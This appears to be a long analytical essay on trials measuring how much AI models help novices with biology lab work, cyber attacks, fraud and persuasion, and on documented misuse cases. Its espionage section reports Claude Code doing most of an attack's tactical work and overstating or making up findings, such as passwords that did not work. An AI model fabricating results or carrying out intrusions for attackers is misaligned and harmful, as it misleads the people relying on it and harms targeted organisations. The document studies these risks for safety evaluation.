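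This comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Extra time alone did not make up for a lack of knowledge, since the control group had the same 90 minutes and did far worse. But experts with an hour longer might have beaten the novices, and experts with models might have beaten them easily. The results suggest that a novice with a model can match an expert working quickly on a written question, but they are much weaker evidence that a model can substitute for an expert's training.

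The models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice as much as the novices using them. On LAB-Bench, the models alone scored 60.5 per cent and the novices using them scored 42.2 per cent. On the test about human pathogens, the novices with models did about as well as the average model alone.

On one test, Humanity's Last Exam, the novices with models seemed to do better than any model alone. They scored 27.8 per cent on this collection of very difficult questions, while the best model scored 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended problems. However, the apparent advantage may not be real. The researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online, and it had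 only 18 tasks, with one participant each.

### The task set with no gain

The longest set of tasks, and the one most relevant to misuse, was a six-part virology design exercise. Access to the models did not measurably improve scores on it. The control group scored 58.2 per cent and the group with models 53.4 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that they gave every participant the scientific paper the exercise was based on. Neither group had to search for the method, only to understand and apply it. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, much of a model's value to a novice may come from finding the right source and extracting the relevant parts, so someone who already had the source would gain much less.

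There are other possible explanations. Only about 15 people did the exercise, so a moderate gain could have gone undetected. When the researchers tested four models alone on it, two refused most or all of the requests, and refusals may also have hindered some participants. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the last section, and had to drop three of its ten marking criteria for the human participants. The results from this set are not enough to conclude that models don't help with sensitive virology.

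The study's finding about safeguards also doesn't support strong conclusions. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. *Novice Uplift?* replies that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger a refusal, and that only the virology exercise was likely to do so. This probably understates how sensitive some of the other tasks were, but the basic objection is sound, because an answer to a question the model had no reason to refuse is not evidence that its safeguards are weak.

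The way the researchers measured this figure makes it even less reliable. They used an AI model to search participants' written reflections for complaints about refusals, and counted anyone who didn't mention a difficulty as having had none, even though the reflection questions did not specifically mention safeguards.

### Small groups and paid volunteers

Zhang and colleagues collected far more data than Anthropic's trials did, but not from many more people. Ten volunteers answered all the written questions, which made up six of the eight sets. Asking each of them many questions gives a precise estimate of how much the models helped those ten, but a different ten might have benefited much more or less. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing instructions for them, so they may have been better at using the models than most novices.

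The control group may have had less reason to keep trying than a real attacker would. The people who answered the written questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, and could stop if they had made no substantive progress since their last half-hourly report. Someone without a model might reasonably have given up on a difficult virology question after an hour, while an attacker who cared about the answer might have persisted for weeks. If the control group gave up too early, the study overestimates uplift.

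Some of the results suggest an error in the opposite direction. On most sets, the scores of people with models kept rising during the session while the control group's scores barely changed, so more time might have increased the difference. People who alternated between conditions may also have used what they learned from a model on later tasks without one. It isn't clear which of these effects was larger.

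### Marks for plans that nobody carries out

All these trials depend on someone deciding what a good answer looks like. A rubric makes the marking more consistent, but an answer can score well because it resembles the expected method rather than because it is likely to work. Anthropic warns that the scoring in one of its automated biology tests may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would not. Judges who mark plans written by people can be more flexible, but they have to predict the result of work they have never seen anyone attempt.

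Written trials also stop before the practical work, where many projects start to go wrong. Anthropic emphasises that a significant gap would remain between writing even a protocol that earns a perfect score and carrying it out, because the work is hard even for experts. Better scores therefore matter little if the person's main obstacle is practical skill or access to materials.

A person with a flawed plan might still succeed by noticing and correcting the mistakes while carrying it out, but a written trial counts every mistake as final. This matters especially for Anthropic's protocol trial, in which the best protocols had only two critical failures. How close those protocols were to success depends on how easily the person could find and fix the failures, which the trial didn't test.

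People would first have to realise that something was wrong, and the volunteers in the novice study were poor judges of this. Models made their confidence somewhat more reliable, but participants with models were still right only about 45 per cent of the time when they were completely confident in an answer, compared with about 35 per cent for those without.

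## Trials in a working laboratory

Laboratory trials test the practical work that written trials leave out, and researchers can measure what volunteers produce instead of asking experts how likely a plan is to succeed. But attempts take days, and volunteers need equipment, safety training and supervision. Few researchers have run such trials, and only one published trial has been both large and long.

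### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024.

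On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. Those who failed could try once more, after which four people with the model and three without it had finished. A chemical analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without. The success rate with the model was three times the rate without it on the first attempt, a third higher after the second, and half higher by the chemical analysis.

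None of these differences means much with so few people. If the model had made no difference, chance would have produced a first-attempt result at least this favourable to the model about 26 per cent of the time. With five people in each group, only a gap at least as wide as four successes to none, or five to one, would be statistically significant.

The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, so that everyone could try as much of the task as possible. More people in the internet-only group failed the first time, so that group probably got more help, which would make the model look less useful than it was.

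The pilot's observations of people at work are more valuable than its scores because they revealed problems that a benchmark of written questions would have missed. In an early version, volunteers used a model with voice and video, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. The final version used o1, which seemed to fix the errors about buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

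The researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without a model, because a control group that mostly succeeds leaves little room for improvement. They also suggest dividing the work into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. They advise recording in detail where participants go wrong and how participants use the model, and not pursuing statistical significance at all, since people vary too much and the trials will usually be too small.

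To find out whether a model helps, researchers need a comparison large enough to rule out luck, although detailed observation is better for learning how it helps. If they follow the advice to choose very hard tasks, hardly anyone may finish them even with the model, leaving too few successes to compare.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The results appeared in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 volunteers were laboratory novices, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They scored about 115 on a reasoning test, above the population average of 100.

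The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using language models. Network controls kept the internet-only group from using chatbots or seeing AI-written search summaries.

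The volunteers worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The volunteers had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could make as many attempts as they liked.

The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that can't copy itself. Together, these three represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA, a relative of DNA, in a sample. All the materials were low-risk, and the researchers used unrelated materials for different tasks so that completing all five tasks would not produce anything dangerous.

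Two coordinators collected both groups' samples under code names and mixed them together. The scientists who tested the samples didn't know which group each one came from, so their expectations about AI couldn't affect the results. The researchers had also decided in advance that their main outcome would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks, which protected them from the kind of dispute that followed OpenAI's 2024 study.

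The table combines figures from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account for general readers. The ratio is the success rate with models divided by the success rate without them.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
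| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with models. The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76 per cent of the time.

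The nine successes also show why multiplying average success rates can mislead. In the internet-only group, the success rates for the three core tasks multiply to about 1.2 per cent, but 6.6 per cent of the group completed all three. People who were good at one task tended to be good at the others, and nobody could attempt the virus task without first growing cells.

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where the P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without, and the P value was 0.025. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. A Bonferroni correction for four tasks would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would have met it.

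The models probably still helped with this task, because half of the group with models had succeeded by day 31, whereas the internet-only group took until day 45 to reach that point. Access to the models multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, similar to the factor of 1.9 for scoring one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test.

### What the trial could have detected

A trial can fail to find a significant difference even when there is one. How reassuring such a result is depends on the trial's statistical power, the chance that it would find a significant difference if the models had an effect of a given size.

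The researchers had planned for a large effect. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet-only group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. If models had nearly doubled the success rate, from the actual baseline of 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent (an odds ratio of 2), the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For a rise to about 17.5 per cent (an odds ratio of 3), the chance was 73 per cent. By a rough calculation, a 90 per cent chance of detecting the smaller effect would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

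Suppose that before the trial someone believed the models either had no effect or doubled the odds of success, and thought the two equally likely. A non-significant result would be about 95 per cent likely if the models had no effect and 64 per cent likely if they doubled the odds. After learning only that the result was not significant, this person should lower the chance of a doubling from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent. If the alternative to no effect had been a tripling of the odds, its chance should fall from 50 per cent to about 22 per cent.

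The range of effects that fit the data is more informative than whether the result was statistically significant. The group with models did 1.4 percentage points worse on the core tasks, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. This is good evidence against the gain of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence against a gain of five points, which would still matter if many people tried.

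Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8 per cent.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related but not identical, and that some volunteers are more skilled than others. Results from tasks with many successes can then inform the estimates for tasks with few. On this analysis, AI access makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is about 86 per cent.

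For the three core tasks combined, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw figure is 0.79. The estimate changes from a disadvantage to a benefit largely because of the better results on individual tasks, so it depends on the assumption that the tasks have something in common. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it less reliable than the outcome they had registered. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none, but its size is very uncertain.

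The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. The group with models was ahead at 21 steps and behind only at the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its shorter account.) The researchers estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through to the end. The result also depends on which steps are counted. The researchers had registered an intermediate milestone for each task, and on the one for producing the virus, the group with models was very slightly behind, at 13.0 per cent against 13.2 per cent. The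 list of 22 steps uses an easier threshold for that stage.

Still, the pattern is plausible. The models seem to have helped people get started, with tasks such as working out an approach and deciding what materials to ask for. An attacker who could keep going longer than eight weeks might turn that head start into a finished project. But with more time, the people without models would have caught up somewhat.

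### What forecasters expected

The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the group with models would complete the core tasks.

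The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. The gap between the groups could be partly chance, because there were only 17 virologists. Still, it is striking that people who do this work for a living expected so many beginners to succeed with a search engine.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and reconsidered a related forecast, the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A small change seems about right, because the trial could rule out only large effects.

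The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of people without them. In that case, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold difference in success rates would slightly more than double the estimated risk. The estimate may have risen less than the success rate partly because the question also covered accidental releases, which have little to do with whether novices can use a chatbot.

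They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for a real repeat in 2026 was a success rate of 7 per cent with models, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. They made these forecasts before anyone had published a close study of what the models told the volunteers.

### Bad advice before the practical work began

The researchers had expected the models to help most with assembling DNA, and they assumed in their sample-size calculation that models would raise success on that task from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent. DNA assembly was the only task on which the group with models did worse.

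Before any practical work, volunteers had to use a computer to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock list and a suitable way of joining them. In the original analysis, this part seemed to have gone well. Of the 77 volunteers with AI models, 60 asked for materials, and 56 of those appeared to have asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the obstacle seemed to be practical skill.

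Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND checked this against the volunteers' notebooks and chat transcripts in November 2026. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 volunteers used a combination of pieces that could not work, and another four had the right pieces but an unsuitable method. That left 29 people whose practical work could have succeeded.

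The 12 successes therefore came from 29 people rather than 56, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41 per cent, instead of 21. The true rate for the whole group may be lower, because the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. But a lack of practical skill was clearly not the only obstacle, because just over half of those who asked for materials had failed before practical skill could make a difference.

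As a rough estimate, if all 60 had made a workable choice and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32 per cent) would have completed the task. That is twice the actual rate and well above the 18 per cent who succeeded with the internet alone. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that everyone was equally good at the practical work.

The models' incorrect advice caused much of the trouble, but the volunteers contributed too by writing poor questions, which the models of mid-2025 handled badly. Of the three parts of assisted success (asking, answering and using), the first two often failed together. Fully explaining the lack of uplift would also require knowing how many people in the internet-only group made a workable choice.

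Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle low-quality questions much better. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. This seems likely for any task in which an early choice at a computer can ruin weeks of practical work. The size of the increase is unclear, because people with better advice may still fail at a later step. No one seems to have published a trial yet in which novices used 2026 models in a laboratory.

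### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Long before chatbots, people disagreed about whether tacit knowledge keeps novices from doing complex biology. When the trial's results appeared, some people took them as confirmation that it does, while others thought the models were not good enough yet. The reanalysis supports the second view for one task.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under experienced supervision. On this account, having instructions is very far from being able to carry them out, and a model that provides more instructions does little to build that ability.

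Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, supports this view with the history of weapons programmes. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute, yet the plant took five years to produce the weapon. Scientists from the institute had to work beside the plant's staff, who then needed years of experiments to adapt the process to local conditions.

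She argues that some of the necessary knowledge is held by individuals, some exists only in a team that has worked together, and some is in an organisation's habits. A person with a chatbot would have little of this knowledge. Secret groups also have difficulty developing it, because the precautions they take to avoid discovery make learning harder.

Jia and colleagues reply that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. By their estimate, basic handling techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure in order, or to spot common problems, takes weeks to months. Learning to work out why something failed when the documentation doesn't cover it takes years. They accept that this last skill is a barrier for novices but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't require it.

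Part of their evidence is that about 7,500 students, including high-school pupils, take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer living organisms. This is fairly weak evidence, because those students have teachers and proper laboratories and don't need to work in secret. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* adds that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. If that is right, models could learn more of it from text than scientists expect.

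The Active Site trial provides some support for Jia and colleagues. Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to tell by sight whether cells are healthy, both standard examples of tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without a teacher. The researchers describe this rate as much higher than anticipated, though they had assumed 53 per cent in their sample-size calculation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People can apparently learn some practical skills without a mentor, but more easily from a demonstration than from text.

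The trial hardly tests Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and they set separate tasks that nobody had to combine. She is mainly concerned with what they left out, such as joining the stages of a project and keeping a group learning over several years. The two sides could both be right about different projects. They disagree mainly about whether someone could do great harm with basic skills alone, which can't be settled by a trial of harmless tasks.

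If novices can learn to grow cells from videos, they can do it with or without a model. A low skill barrier therefore raises the baseline success rate, and doesn't by itself mean high uplift. But it makes the model's help with other steps more dangerous, because fewer people who get good advice will then fail at the lab work.

### What it takes to run such a trial

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, discusses its cost in an essay for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per volunteer, which he considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. He puts LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million. Calling the costs comparable is generous in the second case, since the trial cost nearly five times as much. Benchmarks can also be reused, although Righetti points out that models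 tend to beat new ones within months.

He thinks staff are a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year, much of it spent designing tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting volunteers. Most of the costs are fixed, so once the volunteers are in place, adding another model is fairly easy. He would like permanent teams to run such trials, possibly with pooled funding from AI companies.

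Timing is harder to fix, because a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is far too short for an eight-week trial. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Its volunteers could use GPT-5 from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August, four days before the end, so the results are mostly about older models. The paper appeared six months after the trial ended.

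Righetti proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. If a trial found a problem, the company could strengthen its safeguards on a model already in use. As he acknowledges, this works only if the company can still change the model and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It would not work for a model that people have already downloaded. With trials six months apart, a dangerous model could also stay on the market for some time before a trial found the problem.

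He also warns that a trial may underestimate what people could do outside it. Many volunteers were slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture, which might have helped them find out what went wrong. Other companies may later make a model more useful by building tools around it, including connections to automated laboratories. But the trial was also easier than real life in that the volunteers didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

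Other laboratory studies do little to fill the gaps. The Active Site paper describes such studies as rare, and as small (about ten people), short or both. Its examples are the Los Alamos pilot and work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

The Active Site trial tested whether novices could do something experts already do routinely. The largest gap is that no comparable trial seems to have tested what models add to an expert's work in the laboratory. Righetti expects a trial with experts to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and research on something new has no agreed result to check a sample against. The trial would also need closer oversight, because a successful team might discover something dangerous. He wants researchers to start piloting such trials now, since the methods will probably take several attempts to get right.

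## Cyber attacks, fraud and persuasion

In the laboratory trials, volunteers who got good advice could still fail at the practical work. Cyber attacks and fraud involve less of that work, since an attacker can do everything from a computer and a fraudster mostly needs a victim who believes the story. A model's help might therefore make more difference. But the baseline is also higher, because many people already commit these crimes without AI.

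The table compares the domains on four points that affect how far the reasoning from biology carries over. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Biology | Computer attacks | Fraud | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon a failure shows | Days or weeks | Seconds to hours | Hours or days, when the target stops replying | At once if someone refuses to donate, perhaps never if the aim is to change a belief |
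| Cost of another try | Materials and weeks of work | Mostly time, plus some risk of detection | Very little per message | Very little per conversation |
| People already trying | Very few | Many, including criminals and states | Many | Very many, most of them legally |
| How visible real misuse is | Too rare to show a trend | Victims and AI developers each see part of it | Victims see the loss, but seldom whether a model was involved | Hard to tell from ordinary campaigning |

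An unreliable adviser is much more useful when the user can quickly test its answers and try again. The novice in the earlier example got a usable answer from the model 38 per cent of the time, so five independent tries would produce at least one usable answer about 91 per cent of the time. Five tries at a programming problem may take only ten minutes. The 91 per cent figure is optimistic because a model that makes a mistake once often makes it again.

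The meaning of uplift depends on how many people are already attempting the harm. With a pandemic, the worry is that anyone succeeds at all. Frauds already succeed every day, so the question is how many more would succeed with a model's help. Suppose a fraudster sends 500 messages a week and each has a 1 per cent chance of finding a victim. The fraudster would find five victims a week on average, and at least one in more than 99 per cent of weeks. A model that raised the chance to 1.5 per cent per message would raise the average to 7.5. A model that left the chance unchanged but let the fraudster send 5,000 messages would raise the average to 50. This second effect, volume uplift, is much larger here, and uplift trials don't measure it.

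### Volunteers attacking test systems

Researchers can test cyber attacks more realistically than biological ones, because breaking into a practice system harms nobody. Security professionals train on such systems in "capture the flag" challenges, in which players complete a series of stages to reach a hidden marker.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early uplift trial that Meta ran on its Llama 3 405B model. The volunteers were 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on one hacking challenge with ordinary search engines, then an hour on a similar one with the model.

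The non-experts completed 22 per cent more stages with the model and were about nine minutes faster per stage. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer stages and were less than two minutes faster. None of these differences was statistically significant. None of the non-experts finished a whole challenge, and one expert found the model as bad at the challenges as they were.

Everyone used the model second, so the trial can't separate the model's effect from that of an hour's practice, which would make the model look better than it was. Some volunteers were also short of time in the second hour because the session ran into their meetings, which would make the model look worse. Having half the volunteers start with the model would have removed most of this bias. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only large effects, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

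Much better evidence comes from a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but were not expert attackers. Those with AI could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial had three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish.

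Most estimates of uplift in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 percentage points for technical participants.

An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. If novices made up half the sample, with 39 in each group, and AI raised their completion rate from 20 to 38 per cent, the trial would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. The result is therefore compatible with either a useful gain for novices on easy attacks or no gain at all.

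Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant difference also test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, before anyone treats the result as reassuring. This is good advice, but the limits should depend on the domain. They give a fivefold gain as an example of an effect that a trial should be large enough to detect. That may suit a harm that hardly anyone attempts, but it seems far too high for computer crime, where a model that raised the number of successful attacks by half would already do serious damage.

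The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. In the Active Site trial, models also seemed to help most with getting started on laboratory work. If motivation explains much of the novices' gain, that gain may overstate how much a model would help a criminal, who already has a reason to continue. But a model could then also increase the number of attackers, by motivating people who were only curious to make a serious attempt.

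Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helps some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times raise the AI group's average and hide part of the benefit.

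The models' safeguards were on, and half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Of those, 40 per cent needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals therefore slowed people down, but the published summary doesn't show how many attacks they prevented. The trial also tested chatbots rather than agents that do the work themselves. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to AI agents, which solved each one in under an hour with little guidance.

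It isn't settled whether novices or experts gain more. The RAND figures weakly suggest that novices do, but results from a contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggest that experts do. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges over three days. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results.

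The contest is weaker evidence about cause and effect. The company does not appear to have assigned teams to use AI at random, so teams with agents may have differed from the others in skill or effort. The company also sells cyber training, so it has an interest in finding that training still matters. But both results could be right, because a chatbot that explains the basics helps people who lack them, while an agent may help most when its user can tell that it is making a mistake.

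### The espionage campaign of 2025

Trials like these recruit people with little to gain and stop them after a few hours. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented attack by people with a real motive. The company detected the attack in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

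Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from exploring the targets' systems to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets, and they approved the move from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving what the model had done in one to four hours. These approvals did not protect the targets, because the people giving them wanted the attack to succeed.

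The share of the work that Claude did does not measure uplift. If the operators did 10 to 20 per cent of the work they would otherwise have done, and their time was the only limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. But ordinary automated tools might otherwise have done some of Claude's work. The percentage also covers only tactical work, so it seems to leave out the effort of building the software that coordinated the copies of Claude. A well-resourced state group might also have carried out the same campaign with more staff. In that case, Claude's contribution was cheaper labour, which matters most if it lets the group attack more targets.

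The model's mistakes offset some of the work it saved. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. State hackers can do this checking, but a novice might not notice the errors. The same model could therefore provide large uplift to the group but very little to a novice.

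heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that several independent security experts soon questioned the account. The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders look for the same attacker in their own systems. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, thought the report advertised the model's abilities and gave defenders almost nothing. In a BleepingComputer article preserved by the AI Incident Database, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he expected existing defences to work against the attack because it used open-source tools.

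Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

The missing traces are the most serious problem, since nobody outside Anthropic could check the 80 to 90 per cent figure. The company also had a commercial interest in making its model look capable, though admitting that spies had used it was bad publicity. Beaumont's point about open-source tools is consistent with Anthropic's account, which also describes the tools as mostly ordinary. The point is relevant to how well defenders can cope, but not to whether the model or people did the work. Tentler's doubt was reasonable at the time but is harder to maintain now that RAND's researchers have got agents through complete attack chains with simple instructions.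 Those attacks were on practice systems, however, and don't confirm what happened in September 2025.

### Criminals and weapons builders who used a chatbot

A criminal who used a chatbot may not have gained anything from it. If half the adults in a country use chatbots, roughly half of its offenders will probably use them too, even if the answers are worthless. A chat log can show what someone asked and what the model replied, but not what the same person would have achieved with a search engine instead.

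Developers have more evidence, because they can follow an operation through months of conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The investigators looked for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The company selected the most notable cases, so they reveal little about typical misuse. Anthropic also sees only what people do with its own models.

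Several of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them also ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records and used AI to keep developing it. In one theft, an affiliate took login data covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another breach went from first access to bulk theft in hours.

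These times are impressive, but there are no times for similar thefts without AI to compare them with. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators are well placed to make that estimate, and they are probably right at least that such campaigns now need fewer skilled people. The company also acknowledges that before criminals had AI, they were searching the internet for ways into networks and selling what they found. The most likely uplift is in the number of attacks, since these criminals are opportunists who try many targets and benefit when each one takes less effort.

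Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. The group assigned different copies of the model to write code, do research and review the results. Claude refused many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

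The model clearly did skilled work that the group would otherwise have needed engineers to do. But the group's members already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware, so the case is closer to expert uplift than to a novice building a missile from a chatbot's instructions. Physical work also limited what the model could add, because the group could ask for a diagnosis the same day but would need another rocket to test it.

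In a similar case, a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that a working swarm has flown, so this case also lacks a finished weapon as evidence.

Closing an account is a rough check on how much a project depends on the model. If the work stops, the model was probably important. If it continues at the same pace, either the model was dispensable or the group has switched to another one. A developer rarely sees which of these happened. In the Yemen case, the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude, so losing its accounts may only have slowed it down.

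### When the person is the target

In all the trials so far, the person whose performance the researchers measure is the one using the model. Persuasion is different because the person whose behaviour matters is on the receiving end. A fraudster may use a model to write to a victim, or a campaign may let a model talk to voters directly. In either case, uplift depends on what the target does:

P(target acts | persuader + model) − P(target acts | persuader + baseline tools)

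The baseline for persuasion is what the persuader, or the best person they could have hired, would have said without the model, not what an internet search would have turned up.

The strongest evidence that models can outdo expert persuaders is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In the study, AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

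The donations are the more convincing result. People in a study can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up, but giving money away has consequences. Donations are also a good harmless substitute for fraud, since researchers can't ethically cheat their participants. The substitute is imperfect because people who give to a cause may be glad they did, and many are more suspicious of a stranger who wants money for himself.

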